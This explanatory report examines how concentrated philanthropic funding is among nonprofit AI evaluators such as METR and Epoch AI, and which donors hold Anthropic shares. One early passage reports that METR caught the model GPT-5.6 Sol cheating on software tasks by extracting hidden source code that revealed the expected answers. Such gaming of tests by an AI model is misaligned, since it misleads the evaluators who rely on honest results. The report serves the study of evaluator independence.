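# Philanthropic funding concentration among AI evaluation organizations

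## What are nonprofit AI evaluators, and how does donated money reach them?

An AI evaluator is an organization outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims. The developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments run a few evaluators and some are businesses, but many of the best-known ones began as nonprofits and rely mainly on donations. Much of that money comes from a few foundations and wealthy individuals, some of whom also hold shares in the developers. Judging whether this is a problem requires knowing what evaluators do and who decides where donations go.

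### What an evaluator does

Most people who see an evaluator's results see them in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests and risks. OpenAI's 2026 card for its GPT-5.6 models includes the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risk. PhD-level virologists wrote and peer-reviewed the questions. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and offers four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. SecureBio recruited 36 virology experts, and their average score was 22.1%.

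OpenAI ran 350 of these questions itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three models, scored 55.5%. OpenAI's warning line was 31%, roughly what an expert in the top fifth would get. SecureBio also tested pre-release versions of Sol, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off to show what the model could do without them, and the model's best configuration scored 53.5%. SecureBio concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computational experience, though it found important limits in the model's judgment. OpenAI classed the model as "High" in biology, its label for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. The virology test was one of four that OpenAI used for this classification.

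In a messier case from the same card, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) ran Sol on software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model that METR (2026) had tested in the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, which is too wide to be very informative. METR did not endorse any of these numbers. It still judged, partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

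OpenAI's summary in the card includes the cheating and the judgment but none of the three estimates. METR published those in its own post, which OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve first. METR says it changed no conclusions because of that review.

Evaluators also check developers' safety arguments. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and a nonpublic supplement. The supplement included Anthropic's internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research.

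In *METR Updates & Research Directions*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes (2024), wrote that on a good test, a higher score should mean a more dangerous model, and a particular score should indicate when people need protective measures. The Sol result suggests that this is hard to achieve.

### The organizations

The field is small. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate that dedicated safety evaluation probably employs a few hundred full-time staff in total, including those at government institutes.

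METR mostly tests models and reviews safety claims, and it doesn't always need the developer's cooperation. METR's *Featured Research* lists models from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without company involvement. Apollo Research, a nonprofit project until January 2026, tests models mainly for deception. SecureBio tests models and builds benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that anyone can use to compare models. In SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, its AI team called the virology test its flagship effort of that year.

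Epoch AI mainly builds benchmarks and publishes data on AI trends. Its best-known benchmark, FrontierMath, is a set of very hard mathematics problems. Transluce studies and evaluates models' internal workings as well as their answers. FAR.AI does research and also tests models' safeguards by attacking them. Redwood Research mostly does research and is known for "AI control", the study of how to keep a model from doing damage even if it is trying to.

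These labels are loose. Epoch AI worked on a software engineering benchmark with METR in 2025, for instance, so a grant for benchmarks at one group may affect another group's tests.

### Why donations became the default

The company that makes a model is the obvious customer for an evaluation of it, but an evaluator who needs the next contract has a reason to please the client. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work at evaluators, point to the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting before the scandal that destroyed both firms. They still recommend no particular payment model for AI, because there is little evidence on how alternatives such as payment by insurers or an industry-wide levy would work.

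METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments. In an Effective Altruism Forum post asking for donations, Elizabeth Barnes wrote that METR is careful about funding because it wants to be independent and trustworthy. She also admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", since developers give it free access to their models. The main cost she described was staff. METR has to compete with developers' salaries to hire people who might otherwise work for them, so how fast it can hire depends partly on how much it can raise.

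When these groups began, they also had few potential paying clients. METR's earliest listed evaluation dates from March 2023, and the British government announced its AI Safety Institute only that November. No law required developers to hire outside testers, and participation is still largely voluntary. That left philanthropists already worried about advanced AI to fund the work.

Evaluators now have other income too, in varying amounts. METR has a small contract with the European AI Office and lists Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) among its supporters. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI separately from donations. Developer money can also come through an intermediary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supported the development of SecureBio's virology test through its work with the AI Safety Fund, according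 to the forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

In January 2026, Apollo Research changed from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its work was growing quickly and would be hard to meet at scale as a nonprofit. It raised money from investors to build products, while philanthropy still pays for part of its research and governance.

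### Following a dollar

Donors can give directly to an evaluator, but larger sums often pass through intermediaries. Each route hides different information from outsiders.

Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, investigates projects and recommends grants, most of which Good Ventures pays for. The virology test got money this way, through a $37,000 award in March 2025. Good Ventures, the payer, and Open Philanthropy, the adviser, each list the award in their databases as *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, so anyone who adds the two databases together counts it twice.

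The Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommends grants, which is why METR thanks its supporters for the fund's "recommendations". Most of the money for these grants comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Epoch AI accurately lists the fund and Tallinn as separate donors, but readers who don't know the connection will think they are independent sources. An adviser can also steer many small donors at once. The charity adviser SoGive contacted SecureBio in January 2024 after seeing that another adviser, Founders Pledge, recommended it, according to SoGive's *Call notes with SecureBio*.

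With a **donor-advised fund**, the donor gives money to a charity that runs giving accounts, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later suggests where the money should go. The charity legally owns the money and makes the final decision, though it normally follows the donor's advice. Its tax return lists the grant under the charity's name, not the donor's. Epoch AI names the people behind its larger gifts, including Tallinn; otherwise, outsiders would see only the account provider.

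Online giving platforms similarly obscure where donations come from. METR sends most donors to the platform every.org. According to METR's *Why donate?*, every.org passes the gifts on in batches, so many people's donations arrive as one payment.

In a **pooled fund**, many donors put money into one pot and the fund's managers choose the recipients. METR has received money from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and the German organization Effektiv Spenden. The Audacious Project, a funding collaborative housed at TED, is a looser version that brings donors together around a list of projects. One of these was Canary, a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) names several members of the collective, including the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, but does not specify which of them paid for Canary. From METR's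 accounts alone, a reader could easily miscount the group as one funder or as a dozen.

In a **regranting programme**, a funder gives budgets to individuals, who then make grants on their own judgment. Manifund runs one. Epoch AI credits a January 2025 award for a pilot benchmark to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, "via Manifund". The person named in such an entry may have chosen the project while someone else supplied the money.

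Some donations reach evaluators through a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives the money, keeps the books, usually takes a fee, and spends the rest on the group's work. New groups often need one because they have no charitable status of their own, and many foundations give only or mainly to registered charities. Apollo Research had a fiscal sponsor until its conversion. The new company then paid the nonprofit for its intellectual property, at a price set by an outside valuation firm, because assets bought with charitable money can't simply be handed to a company. METR also started inside another nonprofit, as the evaluations project of the Alignment Research Center, according to the Longterm Wiki. An evaluator's early finances may therefore appear in another organization's accounts.

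### Strings and timing

Donors can also attach conditions to their grants. An unrestricted grant, which donors often call general support, can pay for anything within the charity's mission, such as salaries, rent, or a test devised after the grant was made. A restricted grant pays for a named purpose. The $37,000 for SecureBio was restricted to a study of how well groups of experts, rather than virologists working alone, do on the virology test. The study gave SecureBio a fairer human score to compare with the models' scores, but SecureBio couldn't have spent the money on, say, a new test of cyberattacks.

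Coefficient Giving has given Epoch AI both general support and separate money for computing, a public tracker of data centers, and improvements to FrontierMath. A project grant works much like general support if it pays for something the evaluator would have done anyway, because it frees up other money. If the evaluator invented the project to suit the funder, the restriction does steer the work. You can't tell from a grant's label which of these happened.

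A commitment is money that a funder has said it will give but may not yet have paid. METR announced the Canary funding, about $17 million of which was for METR, as support for future work, and RAND's *Canary* calls it a "philanthropic commitment". Funders often pay such commitments over several years, and the accounting makes them confusing to interpret later.

If a funder promises a US charity $6 million in 2024, with no conditions and paid in three equal yearly installments, standard accounting rules require the charity to record nearly all of it as income in 2024. The recorded amount is slightly less than $6 million because money due later is worth a bit less today. In 2025 and 2026, the charity receives $2 million in cash each year but records almost no new income from that funder. The funder therefore accounts for a much larger share of the charity's recorded income in 2024 than in the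 next two years, even though its payments stay the same. If the promise depends on a condition, such as finishing the first stage of a project, the charity records the income only after meeting it. Any measure of how much an evaluator depends on one funder has to use one method consistently or average over several years.

### What could go wrong

People who worry about evaluators' dependence on a few donors are concerned about four different things. The first is biased findings, since an evaluator might soften or slant a result that would hurt a funder's interests. The second, agenda-setting, is subtler because a funder can decide which questions are studied without influencing the answers. The third is capture, in which an evaluator comes to serve the interests or outlook of a particular group instead of the public it answers to. This can happen without anyone giving an instruction. The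 fourth is a funding cliff, in which an evaluator suddenly loses much of its income because a funder stops giving or a grant ends. This could halt even honest testing.

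## How concentrated is the evaluators' funding?

Epoch AI has received about 96% of its listed donations from Coefficient Giving. Outsiders can't do the same calculation for METR, Apollo Research or FAR.AI, which publish totals or donors' names but not how much each donor gave. A 2026 study of the whole field found that the same few funders recur, but this doesn't show what share of any one evaluator's budget they provide.

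### Three measures

The **top-funder share** is the fraction of an evaluator's income that comes from its largest funder, and therefore the fraction it would lose if that funder left. If an evaluator takes in $10 million and its largest funder gives $6 million of that, the share is 60%.

The top-funder share doesn't reflect how the rest of the money is divided, though. Suppose evaluators A and B each get half their income from one foundation. A gets the rest from one other foundation, while B gets it from fifty donors who each give 1%. The top-funder share is 50% for both, but if each lost its two largest funders, A would have no income and B would keep 49%.

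The **Herfindahl index**, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, takes every funder into account. You square each funder's share and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is one funder's share of the total, s₂ is another's, and so on. For A, the index is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. For B, it is 0.5² + 50 × 0.01² = 0.255. An index of 1 means a single funder, and a value near 0 means many small ones. Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones, so B's fifty small donors together add only 0.005.

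The index is easier to interpret when converted to the **effective number of funders**, which is the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration. It equals 1 divided by the index. A has 2 effective funders. B's index of 0.255 gives 3.9, so its fifty-one funders produce about the same concentration as four equal ones.

The funder of a Coefficient Giving grant could be Good Ventures, which usually pays, or Coefficient Giving, which chooses the grants. The payer matters more for questions about financial interests. Treating Coefficient Giving as one funder instead addresses how many separate people have to be convinced that an evaluator is worth funding.

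### Epoch AI's donor list

Epoch AI names the donors who gave it at least $70,000 and, with one exception, states the amounts. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made nine of these gifts, totaling $47,845,707. The first was $1.96 million in June 2022, when Epoch was new, and the latest and largest was $22.7 million in October 2026.

The other gifts with stated amounts total $2,211,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $646,000, Jaan Tallinn $600,000, Likith Govindaiah $400,000, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, $165,000. Leopold Aschenbrenner's award was $200,000, and Girish Sastry and Carl Shulman gave $100,000 each.

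The listed total is therefore $50,056,707, and Coefficient Giving's share is 0.9558, or 95.6%. The square of that share is 0.9136, and the squares of the other seven shares add up to 0.0004, so the index is 0.914 and the effective number of funders is 1.09. Counting the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Tallinn, its main donor, as one funder leaves the effective number at 1.09.

The October 2026 gift from Coefficient Giving is 45% of everything on the list, so it's worth checking whether it drives the result. It doesn't. Without the two gifts of that month, Coefficient Giving's share is 93.5% and the effective number is 1.14. Splitting the list by year shows how steady the pattern has been:

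| Year of award | Coefficient Giving | Other listed donors | Top-funder share | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.96M | none | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2023 | $7.11M | $0.10M | 98.6% | 1.03 |
| 2024 | $4.13M | $0.08M | 98.1% | 1.04 |
| 2025 | $8.57M | $1.39M | 86.1% | 1.34 |
| 2026, to October | $26.07M | $0.65M | 97.6% | 1.05 |

The table shows awards rather than spending, and the $22.7 million may have to last several years, so Epoch's budget didn't necessarily triple in 2026. Coefficient Giving supplied about six-sevenths of the funding even in 2025, Epoch's most diversified year.

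Epoch's list omits three kinds of income, and including any of them would lower Coefficient Giving's share somewhat. Gifts under $70,000 would probably lower it least. The share would drop to 90% only if Epoch had received another $3.1 million, which would take at least 45 such gifts.

The gift with no stated amount came in December 2025 from Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's research funder. It paid for a pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved mathematics problems. This gift too would have to exceed $3.1 million, more than all the other outside donors together have given Epoch, to bring Coefficient Giving's share under 90%. A gift of $5 million, generous for a pilot, would bring the share to 87%.

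Fees could be a significant part of Epoch AI's income, but it doesn't publish what it earns from paid work for developers or for other clients, such as the hedge fund Bridgewater. Epoch says in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the benchmark's questions, after Epoch had approached several potential funders. The fee for that many questions can't have been trivial. But Epoch says that most of its funding comes from grants and donations. If that's right, fees and investment returns make up less than half of its income, and Coefficient Giving provides at least about 48% of the total.

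The true figure is probably well above that floor. For the share to fall to half, Epoch would have needed about $45.6 million in fees and unlisted gifts, while all its listed donations before October 2026 totaled about $27 million. The figure of about 96% covers only listed donations, but it is safe to infer that the same money made up most of Epoch's income.

### METR

METR names more donors than Epoch but gives almost no amounts. Three sums are on the public record.

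In October 2024, METR announced roughly $17 million for Canary, its part of $38 million from the Audacious Project. METR's tax return for that year, summarized in the news organization ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists contributions of $13,603,035, or 99.7% of its revenue. The rest was investment income, and METR earned nothing from selling services. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months.

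The $17 million from Audacious is 125% of METR's 2024 contributions, so METR must have recorded some of it as income in other years, perhaps because the money was conditional or because METR didn't have a firm promise by December. The part recorded in 2024 could make up anywhere from none to nearly all of that year's contributions. The public version of METR's tax return doesn't show how much, because American charities don't have to name their donors in it.

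Averaging over several years would normally smooth this out, but METR has no earlier year to use. Its net assets at the end of 2024 equaled its surplus for that year, $5,404,631, so it must have started the year with no net assets. It had left the Alignment Research Center only in December 2023.

The donor list is just as inconclusive. METR names seventeen people, groups and funds, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and "individuals from Jane Street", a trading firm, and also thanks "many others". Even without those others, the effective number of funders could be 17, if all seventeen gave the same amount, or 1.2, if one gave 90% and the rest split the remainder equally.

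Coefficient Giving isn't among the seventeen funders METR lists. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article about the independence of AI safety groups, presents this as a deliberate choice. According to the article, METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and METR then diversified away from it. The article cites no source for the motive, and Coefficient Giving could still be a donor, since METR's list ends in "many others". Still, METR would be unlikely to leave out its main funder while naming individuals, so it probably doesn't depend on Coefficient Giving the way Epoch does. It could depend just as heavily on another funder. METR calls the Audacious money its first "institutional-scale" funding, which suggests that for a while one source mattered far more than the others.

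The $71 million was committed over six months, but the money may arrive over several years. Doubling it gives an annual rate of $142 million, about 17 times what METR spent in 2024. If the commitments are instead spread over three years, they provide about $24 million a year. Over five years, they provide about $14 million a year, roughly what METR raised in 2024.

Fundraising also comes in bursts. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said it was still seeking money for its work on capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring. The commitments came in the following months, and nothing suggests that the next six months will bring another $71 million. METR might not be able to spend that much so quickly anyway. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Beth Barnes told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire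 enough researchers despite the money it had raised.

METR could clear most of this up by publishing its largest funder's share of the $71 million, even without naming the funder.

### Apollo Research and FAR.AI

Open Philanthropy's grants to Apollo Research are public, but Apollo's total income is not, so Open Philanthropy's share of it can't be calculated. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, when Apollo was new and planning to work on detecting deceptive models and on AI governance. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $2,178,700 for general support, bringing the total to about $3.7 million.

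A start-up grant of that size was probably a large part of Apollo's first budget. It is weak evidence about Apollo's funding today, because Apollo has raised money from investors since it became a company.

Redwood Research is in a similar position. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts Open Philanthropy's total grants to Redwood at about $25 million, based on the funder's own database. Again, Open Philanthropy's share of Redwood's funding depends on how much other funders gave over the same period.

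FAR.AI announced in January 2026 that it had secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI planned to use some of the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year.

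If the five gave equal amounts and nobody else gave anything, FAR.AI would have an effective number of 5 funders, far higher than Epoch's. If Coefficient Giving gave 80% and the others 5% each, the number would be 1.5. FAR.AI didn't publish the split. It describes its funders as diverse and argues that this will help it withstand changes in funding, but that is true only if no one funder is paying for most of the new researchers.

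Two of FAR.AI's five supporters, the AI Safety Fund and CSET, also pass on other people's money. The developers' Frontier Model Forum supports the AI Safety Fund, and Coefficient Giving has funded CSET. Some of the five may therefore draw on the same original sources, so five probably overstates the number of independent funders.

### The field as a whole

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study from ICML, a large machine-learning conference, lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and maps each one to the organization that did it and to that organization's funders. This can show when the same funder supports several evaluators, which adding up evaluators one by one would miss.

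Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outside evaluators ran the other 166 or so, a little over two per card. The same outside evaluators worked with several developers, and in some cases the developers had helped fund them. Most of the money for the outside evaluations came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it was significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce.

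Some concentration happens by chance, so it makes sense to compare the index with what chance would produce. If twenty evaluators were split evenly among ten funders, the index across the field would be 0.1. If each evaluator instead picked one of the ten at random, some funders would get four evaluators and others none, and the index would average 0.145. A study that found 0.145 in such a field would therefore have no evidence of concentration beyond chance.

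But "significantly" is a statistical term meaning that luck would rarely produce a concentration this high. It doesn't measure how high the concentration is, and with enough evaluations in the sample, a small gap can be significant.

The result also depends on what counts as chance. In my imaginary field, all ten funders are equally likely to turn up. Real funding would easily be more concentrated than that, because a foundation with hundreds of millions of dollars will turn up more often than one with a few million. A stricter model would make each funder's chance of appearing proportional to its budget. If real funding were still more concentrated, something other than budget size, such as a shared adviser, would be drawing funders to the same evaluators.

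Deciding who funded an evaluation also takes judgment. Someone could reasonably count SecureBio's virology test, which OpenAI ran itself, as internal or external, and could credit it to the Frontier Model Forum, to Good Ventures, or to everyone who has ever given SecureBio general support. Counting funders this way also gives Good Ventures' $37,000 award the same weight as a grant of several million dollars. The study is therefore better evidence of how often the same funders appear than of how much each one gives, and it can include only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose.

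In a rough check of the donor lists published by Epoch, METR and FAR.AI, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund appear on all three. Coefficient Giving appears on two and was an early backer of Apollo. This overlap is consistent with the study's finding, though three lists are not enough to prove it.

Funding is concentrated partly because there are so few evaluators to fund. Brundage and colleagues describe only a small number of specialized private evaluators and a few government agencies. When the field is that small, two or three active funders will support much of it.

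Funding concentration across the field and within each evaluator are separate problems, and fixing one can leave the other unchanged. Suppose there are three evaluators of the same size and three funders with the same budget. If each funder pays for one evaluator entirely, every evaluator's effective number of funders is 1, and losing any funder closes one evaluator. If each funder pays a third of every evaluator's budget, the effective number is 3, and losing any funder cuts every budget by a third. The field's concentration index is one third in both cases. Evaluators in the second arrangement can risk displeasing one funder, but they are still exposed to any opinion that all three funders share.

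*Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that the Coefficient Giving pipeline has supplied 30 to 40% of all tracked AI safety funding, or about $336 million since 2017. AI safety is a much larger category than evaluation. I wouldn't rely on these numbers, because the article later gives the same $336 million as the total for all causes since 2011, and they can't both be right. A share of around a third would still be compatible with Epoch's 96%, because a funder can supply a minority of a field's money and nearly all of one organization's.

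### How one funder came to dominate

Coefficient Giving has said that the field relies on it too much. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) describes funding from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asks other donors to join them.

The simplest explanation for the concentration is that Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety long before most foundations took the subject seriously. It had worked on AI safety for nearly a decade by then, and was already active when Epoch began in 2022 and Apollo in 2023. An early funder has an advantage later because it knows the people and can judge whether the last grant went well, while a newcomer has to work that out from scratch. This can lead to repeated grants, and Epoch's list includes general support from Open Philanthropy in every year since Epoch started.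 The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 also removed another large donor.

Philanthropic funding for AI safety was also small. Coefficient Giving estimates that climate work received $9 billion to $15 billion in philanthropic funding in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, only some of which went to evaluators. One large foundation can easily dominate a field of that size, even unintentionally.

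Coefficient Giving wants more funders partly because there are grants Good Ventures won't make, including some to conservative policy groups. It also admits to blind spots, such as being slow to act on its view that technical safety research had become more valuable. It was glad that a separate pooled fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been paying for some of that work in the meantime.

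Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their money from a single source such as Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving points out that this creates an implicit match. If an evaluator won't take more than half its budget from Good Ventures, every dollar from another donor makes room for one more dollar from Good Ventures. With a limit of a third, each outside dollar makes room for 50 cents. Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches.

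Once an evaluator has reached the limit, this kind of match increases its funding without making it less dependent on Good Ventures. If an evaluator with $5 million from Good Ventures and $5 million from others raises another $1 million from other funders, Good Ventures adds $1 million and its share stays at 50%. Matching lowers the share only for an evaluator that starts above the limit. One with $9 million from Good Ventures and $1 million from others would go from 90% to 79% if it raised $2 million from other funders and received a $2 million match.

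Epoch is far above any such limit. Other donors would have to give Epoch about $45.6 million more, over twenty times what they have given so far, to bring Coefficient Giving's share of its listed donations down to half.

Coefficient Giving also claims that it can usually find outside donors opportunities that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Its appeal doesn't show how it calculated this. The reasoning is plausible, since outside donors can fund things Good Ventures won't and can unlock matching money, but the estimate comes from the organization that would be advising those donors.

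Coefficient Giving's partnerships team advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety and offers to build a custom portfolio for anyone giving at least $250,000 a year. An evaluator that gains one of these donors is less vulnerable if Good Ventures changes its mind. But if the donor relies on Coefficient Giving to choose the grants, the evaluator still has to persuade the same people. Coefficient Giving also refers donors to Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which make their own decisions.

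### Who has come in since

Several funders have started giving or become more active since the appeal, although the dates are often vague. Schmidt Sciences made its first listed gift to Epoch two months later and was among FAR.AI's supporters in 2025. METR received its $71 million in 2026, and its donor list now includes Pew and Packard, long-established American foundations that mostly fund other causes. METR doesn't say when they started giving or how much they gave. If their gifts are large, they are the best evidence that evaluators are getting money from outside the usual AI safety funders.

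Founders Pledge, which previously appeared in this field mainly as an adviser to donors, has started funding foundational work on evaluation. One of its grants gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study how to improve AI evaluation. That is tiny beside the funding committed to METR, but small groups can do a lot with $63,000. In mid-2026, Founders Pledge described governments and philanthropists as moving quickly, with the European Union furthest ahead.

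Some of the new entries follow earlier support from related donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's first listed gift to Epoch came in May 2026, but Tallinn himself had given Epoch $600,000 in January 2025.

The appeal has made no visible difference at Epoch so far. Coefficient Giving supplied 93.7% of Epoch's listed donations before October 2025 and 97.2% since then, excluding the Schmidt gift, whose size is unknown.

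This could happen elsewhere, because Coefficient Giving is growing as well. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Coefficient Giving expected in May 2026 to make around $1 billion in grants that year, though it's unclear how much of this was for AI. If the largest funder grows as fast as the newcomers, its share won't fall, even if there are many of them.

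## Which funders have a financial interest in the AI developers being tested?

Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic. Moskovitz's foundation provides most of the donations Epoch AI receives, and Tallinn funds METR, Epoch AI and FAR.AI through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both are **equity-linked donors**, meaning that they or their foundations own shares in an AI developer.

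Both men invested in Anthropic's first big funding round. The company raised $124 million in 2021 at a valuation of $623 million, according to *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), an article in the Estonian business newspaper Äripäev. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). Every million dollars invested in 2021 bought roughly 0.16% of the company. Even if later rounds had diluted that stake to a quarter of its size, it would be worth about $600 million today. An investment that was minor for a rich person in 2021 could therefore be most of that person's fortune now.

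| Who | Stake in a developer | Who owns the shares | Evaluators they fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Anthropic: about $500M in late 2025, at most 0.8% of the company | A nonprofit vehicle, not publicly named | Epoch AI, Apollo Research, FAR.AI, Redwood Research, SecureBio |
| Tallinn | Anthropic: size not public | Metaplanet, his investment company | METR, Epoch AI, FAR.AI |
| Eric Schmidt | Invested in Anthropic in 2021; present stake not public | Not public | METR, Epoch AI, FAR.AI |
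| Anthropic's seven founders | Anthropic: about 1.7 billion shares | The founders | None known |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic: 846.8 million shares | A company that Anthropic owns | None announced |

### Moskovitz and Tuna

Forbes India's profile *Change agents* gives the best account of the couple's stake. Moskovitz invested in the 2021 round, and in early 2025 the couple moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna said they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. Forbes estimated that the stake was worth $500 million in mid-November 2025.

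Forbes later put an upper limit of 0.8% of Anthropic on the donated shares, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. The $500 million figure is about 0.27% of Anthropic at its September 2025 valuation of $183 billion, or less if Forbes used a higher valuation. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 0.27% is worth about $4 billion and 0.8% is worth $12 billion. The $12 billion figure is an upper limit, not an estimate, but it would exceed the $10.1 billion in total assets that Good Ventures reported in its latest available tax filing.

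It's also unclear which legal entity owns the shares. Moskovitz said, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote that the shares didn't go to Coefficient Giving. That suggests Good Ventures owns them, but its filing groups private investments into generic categories and doesn't list Anthropic. The couple also give through donor-advised funds, and if the shares were in one of those, the charity running the account would be the legal owner.

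The couple can no longer get richer from these shares after the transfer, because a US charity can't pay its investment gains to its founders. But the amount they can give away still depends on Anthropic's value. If the vehicle holds 0.8% of Anthropic, a 10% fall in the company's value would cost it $1.2 billion, about twice what the couple donated in their 2025 fiscal year. If it holds 0.27%, the loss would be about $400 million.

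Open Philanthropy made some of its older grants while the Anthropic shares were still outside the nonprofit vehicle. These include about $13.2 million awarded to Epoch AI through 2024 and the start-up grant to Apollo Research.

Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving are legally separate. Coefficient Giving is a limited liability company with several affiliated nonprofits, according to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free*. But Tuna, whose family vehicle holds the shares, chairs Coefficient Giving, which recommends the grants. She and Berger meet weekly to discuss subjects including strategy and how fast to distribute money, though she doesn't usually talk to grantees.

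Most of the argument about Moskovitz's conflicts of interest has concerned Anthropic, but he may have a larger interest in Meta. He co-founded the company as Facebook, and it now builds its own AI models and has piloted risk assessments with METR. His fortune came mainly from his Facebook stake, according to News 24's *Dustin Moskovitz d'Asana est optimiste sur l'IA mais préoccupé par les risques*, a French copy of a 2023 CNBC report. It is unclear how many Meta shares he still has, but a complete account of his conflicts would include the company.

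Most of Epoch AI's funding probably also came from Facebook wealth, because Anthropic's shares had no public market until November 2026. An equity-linked donor did not necessarily sell a developer's shares to pay for a grant.

### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 round. He owns his stake through Metaplanet, and he told an Estonian newspaper that several later rounds had considerably diluted it. The size of the original stake isn't public. In the spring of 2024 he called Anthropic his most prominent investment in AI.

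Äripäev estimated Tallinn's fortune at €474 million in 2024. A 0.05% stake in Anthropic would now be worth $750 million. Unless he has sold most of his shares, Anthropic could easily make up most of his wealth, which would then depend on the company more than Moskovitz's does. There are no reports that he has moved the shares to a charity. Metaplanet is an investment company, so the gains are his until he donates them.

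About 98% of Epoch AI's listed donations have come from Coefficient Giving, Tallinn and the fund he mostly pays for, all linked to an Anthropic stake. FAR.AI hasn't published enough information for the same calculation.

### The other 2021 investors

The unofficial website Neuron Makers names Tallinn, Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, among the backers of the 2021 round. METR's published list of donors includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is linked to Tallinn, and Schmidt Sciences, but not Moskovitz or Good Ventures.

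Schmidt's financial interest is less clear than Tallinn's. He may have sold his shares since 2021, and Schmidt Sciences is a separate organization that may never have owned any. If he still has his shares, METR, Epoch AI and FAR.AI have a donor with a financial interest in an AI developer.

METR doesn't name the "individuals from Jane Street" among its funders or say how much they gave, so they can't be checked against the investors in Anthropic's rounds. Some of them could own shares in a developer, since people at a successful trading firm often have large private investments.

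A list of funders' names wouldn't show which of them own shares in AI developers, because the United States has no general public register of private shareholdings. A company's share-offering prospectus must name its directors, top executives, anyone selling shares in the offering, and owners of more than 5% of a class of voting shares. A donor who owned 0.8% of Anthropic and wasn't selling could go unnamed.

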